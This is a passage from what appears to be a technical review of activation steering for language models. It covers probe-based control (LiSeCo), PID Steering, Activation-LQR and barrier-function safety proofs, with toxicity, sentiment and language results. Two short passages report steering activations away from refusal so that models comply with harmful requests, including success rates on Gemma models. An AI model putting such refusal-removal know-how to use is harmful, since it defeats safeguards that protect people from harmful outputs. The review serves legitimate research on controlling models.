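Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). For prompts, they took the first ten words of texts from the datasets they had used to train the probes. They kept only openings that the scorer rated acceptable, and had each model continue them without control. They then chose equal numbers of openings that had led to acceptable and unacceptable continuations. This gave 500 prompts per model for sentiment but only 160 to 186 for toxicity, because the models seldom produced toxic text without control. The controlled models wrote up to 100 new tokens per prompt.

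The toxicity probes agreed with the scorer on about 90% of held-out texts, compared with about 80% for the sentiment probes. Accuracy stopped improving after roughly the eighth layer, so the controller did not modify activations in the earlier layers.

The probes' predictions always landed in the chosen range, even though the ranges were narrow, from 0–0.02 up to 0.98–1. The formula guarantees this, so the result shows only that the program works correctly.

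In the experiments, the effect on the text was incomplete, and it was similar for toxicity and in all three models. Lowering the target reliably reduces the share of unacceptable texts, but the resulting share doesn't match the target. The same classifier labeled the training data and graded the output, which probably makes the results look better than they would with an independent grader.

The dial also had a wider effect on sentiment than on toxicity, even though the toxicity probes were more accurate. Cheng and Amo Alonso concluded that the labels don't explain the difference. Toxicity labels are nearly all-or-nothing while sentiment labels are spread out, but language labels are also all-or-nothing, and language was the easiest property to steer.

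### Fixed vectors, transport maps and prompts

The paper compares LiSeCo with three alternatives. The simplest is Activation Addition, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). One runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and subtracts one layer's activations for the second prompt from those for the first. The method multiplies the difference by a chosen strength $c$ and adds it to the activations at the same layer when the model processes the user's prompt:

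$$x \;\to\; x + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

This needs no labeled data, but the vector stays the same for every text.

AcT, short for Activation Transport, uses a more flexible change. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, treat each entry of the activation separately. They collect its values in unwanted and wanted texts, sort both lists, and fit a line that takes one to the other:

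$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta$$

Suppose an entry has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in negative texts, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in positive ones. If both sets of values have the same shape, the line is $T(a) = 0.5a - 1.5$. A value of 7, which is two standard deviations above the negative mean, becomes 2, which is two above the positive mean. Subtracting the difference in means would give 4, far outside the usual range for positive texts. A strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the change to apply:

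$$(1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\, T(a)$$

Activation Addition and several similar methods correspond to a line with $\omega = 1$, which shifts every value by the same amount.

AcT's correction, like LiSeCo's, depends on the current activation. But AcT adjusts every entry of the activation whether or not the text needs correcting, while LiSeCo moves the activation only along the probe vector, and only when the probe's reading is out of range.

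AcT has an advantage over LiSeCo because its training accounts for changes made at earlier layers. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the first layer's map, apply it, and then fit the second layer's map to the changed activations, which worked better than fitting all the maps at once. LiSeCo trains its probes on unmodified activations, so after its first correction, the later probes are applied to activations that may be unlike anything in their training data.

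On sentiment, LiSeCo reduced negativity about as well as AcT and better than the other two methods. It also changed texts that were already acceptable less, because it usually didn't intervene on them. The comparison with Activation Addition is weak. Cheng and Amo Alonso tried one pair of prompts per task, three layers and six strengths. Every strength of 1 or more tended to produce repeated tokens, and the best setting they found had a strength of 1. They also list "optimism" as the starting point for the sentiment vector and "despair" as its target, which is the wrong way round for reducing negativity. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but if not, it would explain some of Activation Addition's poor results.

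In the prompting baseline, versions of the models trained to follow instructions were asked to avoid negative content and continue the text. LiSeCo did better on sentiment than this baseline, but prompting can be much stronger. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a new steering vector beat AcT and the other activation methods in the comparison, yet prompting still did best on AxBench, a benchmark for steering text toward given concepts.

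### Switching languages

Language is a useful test case because it's easy to tell whether a text is in Spanish. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained probes on 2,010 sentences from Wikinews and similar sites, each in English and Spanish, and limited the probability of English to 0.005. They then tested other kinds of English prompts, 100 of each. The numbers are the average probability that the continuation was Spanish, according to a separate language classifier.

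| Prompts | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training texts | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Program code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama and Mistral kept most of their performance and even wrote their code comments in Spanish. Gemma's score fell from 0.913 to 0.287, often because it switched to another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. The probe had only learned to separate English from Spanish, so any text sufficiently unlike English can pass. Sentiment probes have a similar weakness, because text can be far from negative without being positive, as with a train timetable or most nonsense.

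In *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on eight models and 12 language pairs. Each model read a short story in one language and had to write the story's last sentence in another, without being told to switch. A sentence counted as a success only if it was in the right language, well formed, and closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one. They compared the approach with a method that adds the difference between the two languages' average activations at one layer, chosen separately for each model.

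With the same setting for every model, LiSeCo did better than the difference-in-averages method on five of the eight models and worse on EuroLLM and Gemma 3, with no clear difference on Qwen 3. LiSeCo could steer all the models into English, but in EuroLLM it worked for only one other pair, English to Spanish. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the probe may have found a boundary that separates the languages accurately but that the model doesn't use when it chooses a language. They also note that each side of a two-language boundary contains other languages.

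The best setting in that study limited the unwanted language's probability to $10^{-8}$, the lowest value tried, which corresponds to a reading of about −18.4. In the earlier example, this limit would change the correction from −1.05 to −5.1 times the probe vector. About a thousand training sentences per language are too few for a probe to reliably estimate a probability of one in 100 million. At such values, the limit in effect only sets the strength of the push, and the user has to tune it by trial and error, as with Activation Addition.

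### Reading a property and controlling it

LiSeCo uses a single vector both to measure a property and to change it, which can fail if the model's later layers don't use what the vector measures. Suppose an activation has two entries that rise and fall together in ordinary text, both higher when the text is more negative. A probe could read sentiment from either entry. Say it uses only the first, with $w = (2, 0)$, while the model's later layers use only the second. An activation of $(1, 1)$ has a reading of 2, and LiSeCo changes it to $(-1.099, 1)$, which lowers the reading to −2.197. The reading is now in the allowed region, but the text is the same as before. The probe could still be perfectly accurate on ordinary text, because the two entries always move together in its training data.

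Using one vector for both purposes relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give two formal versions of the hypothesis, one connected to probing and one to steering, and show that they agree if lengths and angles are measured with a particular "causal" inner product. LiSeCo finds the shortest correction using ordinary Euclidean distance, so the direction it steers in need not be the best one, even if the hypothesis is true.

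*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are approximately linear, from a strong form, that nearly all are. It adds that a partial fit is often enough for steering. That's plausible for a method that only has to make positive text more common, but guaranteeing a property of the text would require an exact fit.

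The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an accurate probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, and that later layers may never use what it detects. Testing this requires changing the activation and observing the effect. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) did this for language in seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, comparing a direction that separates two languages with random directions of the same length. In one model, pushing toward Chinese made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push, so the direction mattered and not just the size of the change. Srivastav also found it easier to steer toward English than away from it, consistent with the results on EuroLLM and Gemma 3.

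Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, reports the opposite result for a different property. The study examined medical questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. But 29 ways of pushing the activations, tested on 1,273 questions, produced essentially no improvement. The same code could change how often the model refused requests, so the steering itself worked. Liu also found that probe vectors and differences between averages classified the failures about equally well but pointed in different directions, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose which way a controller should push.

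This evidence is less discouraging for sentiment than for medical reasoning, because the medical probe was barely better than guessing and LiSeCo's results show that moving activations along its probe directions does change sentiment. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found vectors that make a model perform a task even though the model's own output layer can't decode the task's answer from its activations.

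### Openings that are already negative

All the sentiment and toxicity tests began with acceptable prompts. Cheng and Amo Alonso noticed that LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property, and they recommend using it to prevent that property rather than to remove it. A prompt that is already negative, such as a customer's complaint about a broken parcel, would therefore be a harder case than their results suggest.

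The English-to-Spanish examples show the delay. Given the opening of a sentence about flights, Gemma finished it in English and then continued "You can also take a vuelo de avión". The controller had kept the readings in range from the first new token, so the guarantee held even while the output was in English.

One likely reason is that LiSeCo corrects only the newest token's activation. At every layer, that token also draws on the stored "keys" and "values" of earlier tokens, which the model doesn't recompute, so the negative words in the prompt continue to influence each new token. In a rhyme experiment in *What's the plan?* (2026), steering the line break between two lines of verse changed the rhyme less than steering the word before it. The paper suggests a similar explanation, that later tokens may still have got information directly from the unsteered word.

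*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that instead changes the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. This could in principle weaken the prompt's influence at its source. According to the same paper, a correction to the current activation also affects later tokens. This may be why LiSeCo often succeeds after a delay, as each corrected token becomes part of the context for the next and the new language gradually makes up more of that context.

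*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a more general account. It treats the model as if it were weighing the evidence for two hypotheses, such as "this text is negative" and "this text is not". Steering changes the starting odds and the prompt adds evidence, and on a logarithmic scale the two add up:

$$\text{log odds} = \text{starting log odds} + \text{evidence from the text} + \text{effect of steering}$$

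Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log odds of a negative continuation are −1 after a neutral opening and that steering lowers them by 3. Steering then reduces the probability of a negative continuation from 27% to 2%. If a negative opening raises the log odds by 4, the same steering reduces the probability from 95% to only 50%.

This formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the answers of Llama 3.1 8B on held-out data, but the tests mostly used yes-or-no questions about personality and pushes of a fixed size. LiSeCo pushes harder when the probe reading is higher, so it should partly offset a negative opening. However, it can offset only the negativity that its probes detect in the newest token, not what later layers take directly from the prompt.

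## Correcting activations in proportion to a measured error

LiSeCo treats each layer separately and intervenes only when the reading is out of range. If the same error returns at layer after layer, the method removes it each time but does not strengthen the correction. Most industrial controllers instead aim at one target value, called the *setpoint*, and many also use the history of the error. Two recent methods apply such controllers to a model's activations.

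### Three terms and a small example

Both methods treat layers as time steps. If $y(k)$ is the measured value of some feature at layer $k$, such as how negative the activation looks, and $y^*$ is the target, the error is $e(k) = y^* - y(k)$. A PID controller computes its correction from three terms, the proportional, the integral and the derivative:

$$u(k) = K_p\, e(k) + K_i \sum_{j<k} e(j) + K_d\,\big(e(k) - e(k-1)\big)$$

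The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the sum of past errors, and the derivative term to the latest change in the error. The gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ set how strongly each term acts.

A proportional term alone usually stops short of the target. Take a system whose state is a single number, with a target of 0:

$$x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + u(k) + 0.2$$

The state $x$ halves at every step, and a constant disturbance then adds 0.2. (A negative prompt might act like this if every layer brings in a little more negativity from the earlier words.) Without control, $x$ settles at 0.4. The proportional correction $u = -0.5x$ cancels the term $0.5x(k)$, and $x$ settles at 0.2. It can't stay at 0, because the correction is also zero at that point and the disturbance pushes the state away. A higher gain $K_p$ shrinks the remaining error, which is $0.2/(0.5 + K_p)$. But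 above $K_p = 1.5$ the state oscillates more and more widely, so no stable proportional controller can reduce the error to 0.1.

An integral term with $K_i = 0.25$ removes it. Starting from $x(0) = 1$:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| With integral term | 1 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.088 | −0.063 | −0.015 |

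The running total of $x$ approaches 0.8. The integral term then contributes $-0.25 \times 0.8 = -0.2$, which cancels the disturbance even though the current error is zero. Before settling, the state overshoots to −0.1, because the total that built up early takes time to shrink. A derivative term can reduce the overshoot, but it needs careful tuning. In this example, $K_d = 0.1$ reduces the overshoot to 0.096, while $K_d = 0.2$ increases it to 0.106.

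### PID Steering

In October 2025, Nguyen and colleagues applied this formula to activations under the name PID Steering. They needed an error, but nobody knows what the activations for a particular negative text would have been if the text were positive. They therefore use averages. A program runs prompts with the wanted property and prompts without it through the model, averages each group's activations at every layer, and subtracts:

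$$r(k) = \text{mean}\big[x_{\text{wanted}}(k)\big] - \text{mean}\big[x_{\text{unwanted}}(k)\big]$$

This difference in means replaces $e(k)$ in the PID formula, which gives one steering vector per layer. Suppose, in one dimension, that the differences at the first three layers are 2, 1.5 and 1, and that the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 1, 0.05 and 0.01. The third layer's vector is then $1 + 0.05 \times 3.5 - 0.01 \times 0.5 = 1.17$, whereas a purely proportional method would use 1.

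Several earlier methods fit the formula with $K_i = K_d = 0$. Activation Addition adds a multiple of $r(k)$. Mean-AcT, the version of AcT that only shifts averages, does the same, but measures each layer's difference after steering the layers before it. Nguyen and colleagues also include directional ablation, which removes the activation's component along $r(k)$, but it fits less closely because the amount it removes depends on the current activation.

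PID Steering uses feedback only in its sequential version, and only while the program builds the steering vectors. The program steers the unwanted training prompts at one layer, measures the average difference that remains at the next, and computes the next vector from that difference. In the non-sequential version, all the differences come from unsteered activations, so there is no feedback loop. In both versions, the vectors are fixed by the time a user's prompt arrives, and every text gets the same ones. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, therefore describe the method as effectively open-loop.

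The distinction matters because the main advantage of an integral term is that it removes persistent errors, and here it does so only for the average training prompt. If a user's prompt is more negative than that average, nothing measures the difference, and the prompt gets the same correction as any other. The average error can also be zero while individual errors are large, such as 3 for one prompt and −3 for another.

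### What the stability results assume

Nguyen and colleagues describe the average error $\bar e$ with

$$\bar e(k+1) = \bar A(k)\,\big(\bar e(k) - u(k)\big) + w(k)$$

Here $\bar A(k)$ is the average response of layer $k$ to a small change in its input, and the disturbance $w(k)$ is everything this linear description leaves out, including differences among the prompts. They prove that proportional steering keeps the error bounded if $K_p$ is close enough to 1, but that some error remains if $w$ settles at a nonzero value. They also prove that an integral term cancels the part of $w$ that a change to the activations could have produced. For this second result, they assume that $w$ is bounded, that the norm of $\bar A(k)$ never exceeds $M$, and that $q + M K_i < 1$, where $q$ is a bound on the norm of $(1 - K_p)\bar A(k)$.

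The proof of the integral result contains an algebra error. It bounds the growth of the error and its running total with the matrix

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} q & M K_i \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and needs both eigenvalues of $H$ to be smaller than 1. The determinant is $q - M K_i$, but the paper has $q + M K_i$. With the correct sign, one eigenvalue is above 1 for every positive $K_i$, so the argument doesn't go through. The result itself is also false as stated. Suppose every layer halves a push and reverses its direction, so that $\bar A = -0.5$, with $K_p = 1$ and $K_i = 0.1$. The condition holds, since $0 + 0.05 < 1$, but the integral term keeps pushing the wrong way and the error eventually grows by almost 5% per layer.

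In one dimension, the condition is sufficient if $\bar A$ is constant and positive. Layers probably rarely reverse a change to the activation completely, because each layer adds its output to the activation it received. So PID Steering may well be stable in practice, but the published theorem doesn't prove this, and the proof for the full PID controller relies on that theorem.

The experiments are more reassuring. Nguyen and colleagues tracked the part of the average error that still pointed in its original direction, in an untrained 150-layer network and in Qwen 2.5 3B. With proportional steering alone, this part leveled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot. This matches the pattern in the small example, though again only for averages.

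### Toxicity results for PID Steering

Neither this method nor Activation-LQR (below) was tested on sentiment, so toxicity is the closest substitute. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings with toxicity scores. They repeated this ten times and counted toxic continuations with a classifier. Without steering, 4.17% of Gemma's continuations and 5.80% of Llama's were toxic. Sequential Mean-AcT, the corresponding proportional method, lowered these shares to 0.68% and 1.21%, and the PID version lowered them to 0.51% and 0.72%. PID's improvement over the proportional method is about as large as the reported spread between runs. When a language model judged the continuations instead, the shares were higher overall, at 2.90% and 4.36% under PID.

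They also tested how well steering can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. On most models, PID succeeded only one or two percentage points more often than the plain difference in means, which is about two prompts in a test set of roughly 100. Its lead was larger on a Gemma model whose training had made refusals harder to undo, where it succeeded 34.75% of the time, compared with 23.12% for the best alternative.

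When Skifstad and colleagues ran the toxicity comparison themselves, with different sampling settings, PID no longer had a consistent advantage. On Gemma 2 2B, 0.86% of continuations were toxic with PID, compared with 0.50% with Mean-AcT. Neither method worked on Qwen 2.5 14B.

### Finding the right strength for each text

To benefit from the integral term on a particular text, the loop has to run while the model writes that text. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) does this in a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over several passes instead of adding one token at a time. It assumes that the measured quantity $p_t$ responds to the steering strength $u_t$ at pass $t$ according to

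$$p_t = c\,p_{t-1} + b\,u_t + d$$

where $c$ says how much carries over from the previous pass, $b$ how strongly steering acts, and $d$ how far the model drifts toward its own answer. A constant strength reaches the target $s^*$ only if it is at least $\big((1-c)s^* - d\big)/b$. With $c = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and a target of 0.8, a text with a drift of −0.1 needs a strength of 0.5, and one with a drift of −0.3 needs 0.7.

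A constant steering strength has to be high enough for the text that needs the most steering, so it is too high for all the others. A proportional-integral loop reaches the strength each text needs without requiring the values of $b$, $c$ or $d$, while a purely proportional loop again settles at a nonzero error. Feedback doesn't help if a text needs so much steering that the model becomes incoherent, because the loop would settle at that same strength. The result also applies only until the model generates the token that contains its answer, because the loop can't change the answer after that.

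### Planning the corrections with Activation-LQR

In April 2026, Skifstad and colleagues introduced Activation-LQR, a controller for ordinary language models that measures the error at every layer for every new token. It is named after the linear quadratic regulator, a control method from 1960. It takes into account what later layers will do to each correction, as well as reacting to errors, which is all a PID controller does.

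The method starts from the same difference in means $r(k)$. Its length is $\mu_k$, and $v_k$ is the unit vector in the same direction. The feature value of an activation $x_k$ is $v_k \cdot x_k$, and the target is $\lambda\mu_k$, where the user chooses a single number $\lambda$ for all layers. The smallest change that reaches the target at one layer is a push along $v_k$, as in LiSeCo. Activation-LQR doesn't simply apply this push, because a smaller one might be enough if the later layers amplify it.

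To plan ahead, the method *linearizes* each layer. It computes a matrix $A_k$, the Jacobian, that describes how small changes in the layer's input affect its output. If $\delta_k$ is the deviation from a reference activation (the average over wanted texts), then

$$\delta_{k+1} \approx A_k \delta_k + u_k$$

The designer then chooses weights $Q_k$ for the deviations and $R_k$ for the corrections, and the controller minimizes

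$$\delta_T^\top Q_T\, \delta_T + \sum_{k<T} \big(\delta_k^\top Q_k\, \delta_k + u_k^\top R_k\, u_k\big)$$

This problem has an exact solution, which a program computes backward from the last layer $T$. Starting with $S_T = Q_T$, it repeats

$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k, \qquad S_k = Q_k + A_k^\top S_{k+1}(A_k - K_k)$$

The matrix $S_k$ gives the penalty for a deviation at layer $k$ if all later corrections are optimal, and $K_k$ is the gain.

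With one step and all constants equal to 1, the gain is $K = 1/(1+1) = 0.5$, so the controller corrects half the error. If the error is 4, this correction leaves 2 and the cost is $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. The cost would be 16 with either no correction or a full correction. With two steps to go, $S$ rises to 1.5 and the gain to $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$, because any error left after the correction adds to the cost at two later points instead of one.

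While the model writes, the program takes the feature value actually observed and applies

$$u_k = \big(\lambda\mu_k - v_k \cdot x_k\big)\,K_k v_k$$

The gains stay fixed, but the correction depends on the text being generated, so this is feedback in the everyday sense. The overhead is manageable. On Llama 3 8B, generation slowed from 47 to 34 tokens per second, and the gains took up about 2 GB of memory.

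The loop has no integral term, so it doesn't remove a constant disturbance, and it doesn't keep a running total of the error from one token to the next. In the small example from the start of this section, with both weights equal to 1, the long-run LQR gain is about 0.27 and the state settles at 0.26. The simple proportional controller gets closer to the target, at 0.2, because LQR also penalizes large corrections.

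### Are layers linear enough?

The method computes its gains once, offline, so the matrix $A_k$ must be similar across texts. Skifstad and colleagues tested this by computing 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma 2 2B and comparing them in pairs. Their score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the main output directions of two matrices overlap. For unrelated prompts, it reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle ones. For prompts that were all about clouds, the middle layers scored about 0.5. Results were similar in three other models, and some overlap remained between English and Japanese prompts and between program code and jailbreaks.

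This only partly supports the approximation. It is least accurate in the middle layers, and errors there carry over to later layers. The score also doesn't measure which *inputs* a matrix responds to. Two layers that write in the same direction but respond to different features could get a perfect score, even though a controller would have to treat them differently.

Skifstad and colleagues also bound the deviation at each layer:

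$$\|\delta_k\| \le \|\Phi_{k,1}\|\,\|\delta_1\| + \sum_{i<k} \|\Phi_{k,i+1}\| \Big(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \tfrac{L_i}{2}\|\delta_i\|^2\Big)$$

Here $\Phi_{k,j}$ is the product of the matrices $A - K$ from layer $j$ to layer $k-1$, $\varepsilon_i$ is the mismatch between the averaged reference path and a path the model could follow, and $L_i$ measures how far the layer departs from linearity. For instance, if every layer halved the deviation and added at most 0.1, the bound would approach 0.2. If the layers amplify deviations, the bound grows with depth and soon becomes too loose to be useful.

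The theorem assumes that the correction is $-K_k\delta_k$, which responds to the entire deviation, but the controller that Skifstad and colleagues ran measures only the component along $v_k$. Deviations in other directions can grow undetected, and a later layer may turn them into errors in the feature. The version of the bound for feature values also assumes that the reference activations have the target value. Suppose toxic texts have an average feature value of 2 and harmless ones 5. The target is $\lambda$ times the difference, so $\lambda = 1$ sets a target of 3, which is closer to the toxic average. Only $\lambda = 5/3$ would match the reference, and the right $\lambda$ can differ from layer to layer.

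In ten test runs on Gemma 2 2B, the deviation stayed within the bound. But those runs followed a complete reference path, as the theorem assumes, and each $L_i$ was the largest value in a sample, so a new prompt could exceed it. The bound became looser with jailbreaks and prompts in other languages, though tracking remained stable.

### Results with and without planning

Skifstad and colleagues also built S-PID, a PID controller that uses their measured feature error while the model generates text. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, averaged over five runs of 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. PID-AcT is PID Steering applied to Mean-AcT.

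| Model | No steering | Mean-AcT | PID-AcT | S-PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.26 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26 | 3.64 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.64 | not tested | not tested | 2.32 | 1.12 |

Activation-LQR reduced toxicity the most on all five models, although about a fifth of it remained on the largest. The comparison between PID-AcT and S-PID comes closest to testing whether live feedback helps. Their results were almost the same on the two smallest models but very different on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen. S-PID also defines its target differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Activation Addition reduced toxicity to 0.16% on Qwen, practically the same as Activation-LQR, but Qwen then did much worse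 on a general knowledge test.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Activation-LQR raised the score from 46.2% to 63.6% on Llama 3 8B and from 53.2% to 76.3% on Qwen 2.5 14B. S-PID reached 63.0% on Llama and 61.5% on Qwen, so planning ahead helped only on Qwen. The steering directions came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has the same questions as the test version, so all the contrastive methods probably scored higher than they would on new questions.

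### Does the right feature value give the right text?

All of this assumes that an activation with the target feature value leads to text with the wanted property. For toxicity, raising the target steadily reduces the share of toxic text. On a harder set with only highly toxic openings, 39.7% of Llama 3 8B's continuations were toxic without steering. With Activation-LQR, the share fell to 19.2%, 13.2%, 7.6%, 3.7% and 1.3% as $\lambda$ rose from 0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5.

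Two methods given the same target can still produce very different text. At $\lambda = 1$, S-PID left 2.7% of these continuations toxic and Activation-LQR 13.2%, presumably because S-PID enforces the target more firmly. S-PID also became incoherent at lower settings than Activation-LQR did. The effect of a given $\lambda$ varies by subject too. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories toward football and church at the same time, with the same $\lambda$ for both, football appeared in 61% of the stories and church in 18% at $\lambda = 1$, rising to 90% and 62% at $\lambda = 2.5$. A user who wants church in nine stories out of ten would have to measure the necessary $\lambda$ for church rather than infer it from the football results.

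Activation-LQR failed most clearly in the jailbreaking test on Gemma 2 9B, which refused all 104 harmful requests without steering. Pushing the model's activations away from refusal eliminated the refusals, but only 14% of the replies did what the request asked. The rest neither refused nor complied. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that complying is related to not refusing but distinct from it in the activations, at least at the last token. Applying the correction at every token position raised the success rate to 77%. A text steered away from negative sentiment could easily end up neither negative nor positive in the same way.

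### A target or a region

Even so, a target lets a user ask for mildly or strongly positive text and adjust the setting until the results look right. A region like LiSeCo's only separates acceptable text from unacceptable, so barely acceptable text gets no correction. A target also gives the controller an error at all times, which it can add up or plan around, whereas the error inside a region is zero by definition.

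The drawback is that the controller also changes texts that were fine, pulling a text back down if it is more positive than the target. This extra control is mostly unnecessary for guaranteeing that text never turns negative, so a region suits that goal better. A narrow region, like the tightest ones in LiSeCo's tests, is close to a target anyway, and LiSeCo always puts the probe's reading inside it. Activation-LQR deliberately stops short of its target when the remaining correction would require too large an intervention, so it offers a weaker guarantee about the activations, even though it did well in the toxicity tests.

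## Proofs that a model's internal state stays in a safe set

LiSeCo measures and corrects the same activation, so it can always bring the probe's reading back into range. Two theoretical papers address a harder problem, in which the controller may change only the first token's activation. They prove that the last token's activation, from which the model predicts the next word, stays safe at every depth. BarrierSteer applies some of the same mathematics to real models. All this work deals with toxic or harmful text, but the proofs would apply equally to a score for negative sentiment.

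### The barrier theorem in continuous time

Miyaoka and Inoue's filter checks a score once per token. Engineers first developed barrier functions for systems that change continuously, such as cars, whose motion has the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

Here $\dot x$ is the rate at which the state $x$ changes, $f(x)$ is the motion without control, and $g(x)\,u$ is the effect of the control input $u$. The state is safe if $h(x) \ge 0$. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the basic result to Nagumo in the 1940s: a system stays safe exactly when $h$ is never falling at the moment it equals zero. A controller that relied on this rule alone could wait until the last instant to act. The modern condition applies throughout the safe set. In its simplest form, it is

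$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

It follows that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so $h$ stays positive if it starts positive. For example, with $h(0) = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the lower bound on $h$ is about 0.18 after one unit of time and 0.07 after two.

The theorem assumes that $h$ is smooth, that its gradient isn't zero on the boundary of the safe set, and that every state has some input that meets the condition. Any controller that always picks such an input, and varies it continuously with the state, then keeps the system safe. If noise pushes the system out of the safe set, meeting the same condition brings it back.

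*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) gives the discrete-time form of the barrier condition, $h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,h(x_k)$, where $\Delta t$ is the step length. The token filter applies the same test, with $\gamma = 1 - \alpha\,\Delta t$.

### A transformer as a flow over depth

*Local Projected Controllability of Nonlocal Continuity Equations* (2026) notes that each layer's correction has the form of an Euler step, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. As the number of layers grows and each correction shrinks, the steps approach a continuous flow in which depth corresponds to time.

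Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, use such a flow as their model of a transformer. It includes attention, through which tokens influence one another, and the feedforward step, which works on each token separately. The activations stay on an ellipsoid because each layer rescales them to a fixed size. If $y_i$ is the activation of token $i$ and there are $k$ tokens, then

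$$\dot y_1 = u, \qquad \dot y_i = F_i(t, y_1, \dots, y_k) \quad \text{for } i = 2, \dots, k$$

The part of $u$ that would take $y_1$ off the ellipsoid has no effect. The first token is an extra one placed before the prompt. Unlike an ordinary prefix, it moves while the model computes, and the controller determines how it moves.

A scorer $a(y_k)$ rates the toxicity of the text together with the next token that $y_k$ would predict. With a limit $c$ on toxicity, the safe set is given by

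$$h = c - a(y_k) \ge 0$$

### Why the input works through the second derivative

The controller moves the first token, but the score depends on the last one. The rate of change of $h$ is

$$\dot h = -\nabla a(y_k) \cdot F_k(t, y_1, \dots, y_k)$$

This formula contains the *position* of the first token but not its velocity $u$, so no choice of $u$ changes $\dot h$ at that moment. The input first appears one derivative later:

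$$\ddot h = -\nabla a(y_k) \cdot M u + (\text{terms without } u), \qquad M = \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial y_1}$$

Engineers call this *relative degree two*, because the input first appears in the second derivative. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) illustrates it with cruise control. If $h$ is the gap to the car ahead minus the minimum distance, $\dot h$ is the difference in speed. Braking changes the car's speed, which then changes the gap.

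The solution is to put a second barrier around the first. One defines

$$h_1 = \dot h + \alpha h$$

and makes the controller satisfy $\dot h_1 \ge -\alpha_1 h_1$. If $h_1$ starts at zero or above, it stays there, so $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ always holds and $h$ stays safe as well.

Suppose a car has 10 meters to spare and is closing at 4 meters per second, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha_1 = 1$. Then $h_1 = -4 + 5 = 1$, and the condition requires the car to brake by at least 1 meter per second squared. With the same gap but a closing speed of 8 meters per second, $h_1$ would be $-3$, and the guarantee wouldn't apply. The guarantee also fails if the brakes are too weak to meet the condition, a conflict that Xiao and Belta discuss at length.

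For the transformer, Silvestre and his co-authors prove that $h$ is a second-order barrier function under two conditions. The scorer's gradient must be nonzero outside the interior of the safe set, and $M$ must have full rank, meaning that the first token can change the last token's velocity in every direction. If both conditions hold and the input is unlimited, the controller can always meet the condition on $h_1$. They also prove that, at any state, $M$ has full rank for almost every choice of attention weights. They leave the design of the controller to later work and report no experiments.

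### Keeping a fixed distance from the limit

A barrier function allows $h$ to come arbitrarily close to zero, where a small error could push it over the limit. Singh and colleagues keep the same model of a transformer but require $h$ to stay above a margin $\varepsilon$. They use a *Barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that grows without bound as $h$ approaches the margin:

$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h - \varepsilon}, \qquad h > \varepsilon$$

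They also choose a comfortable distance $h_c$ above the margin and require

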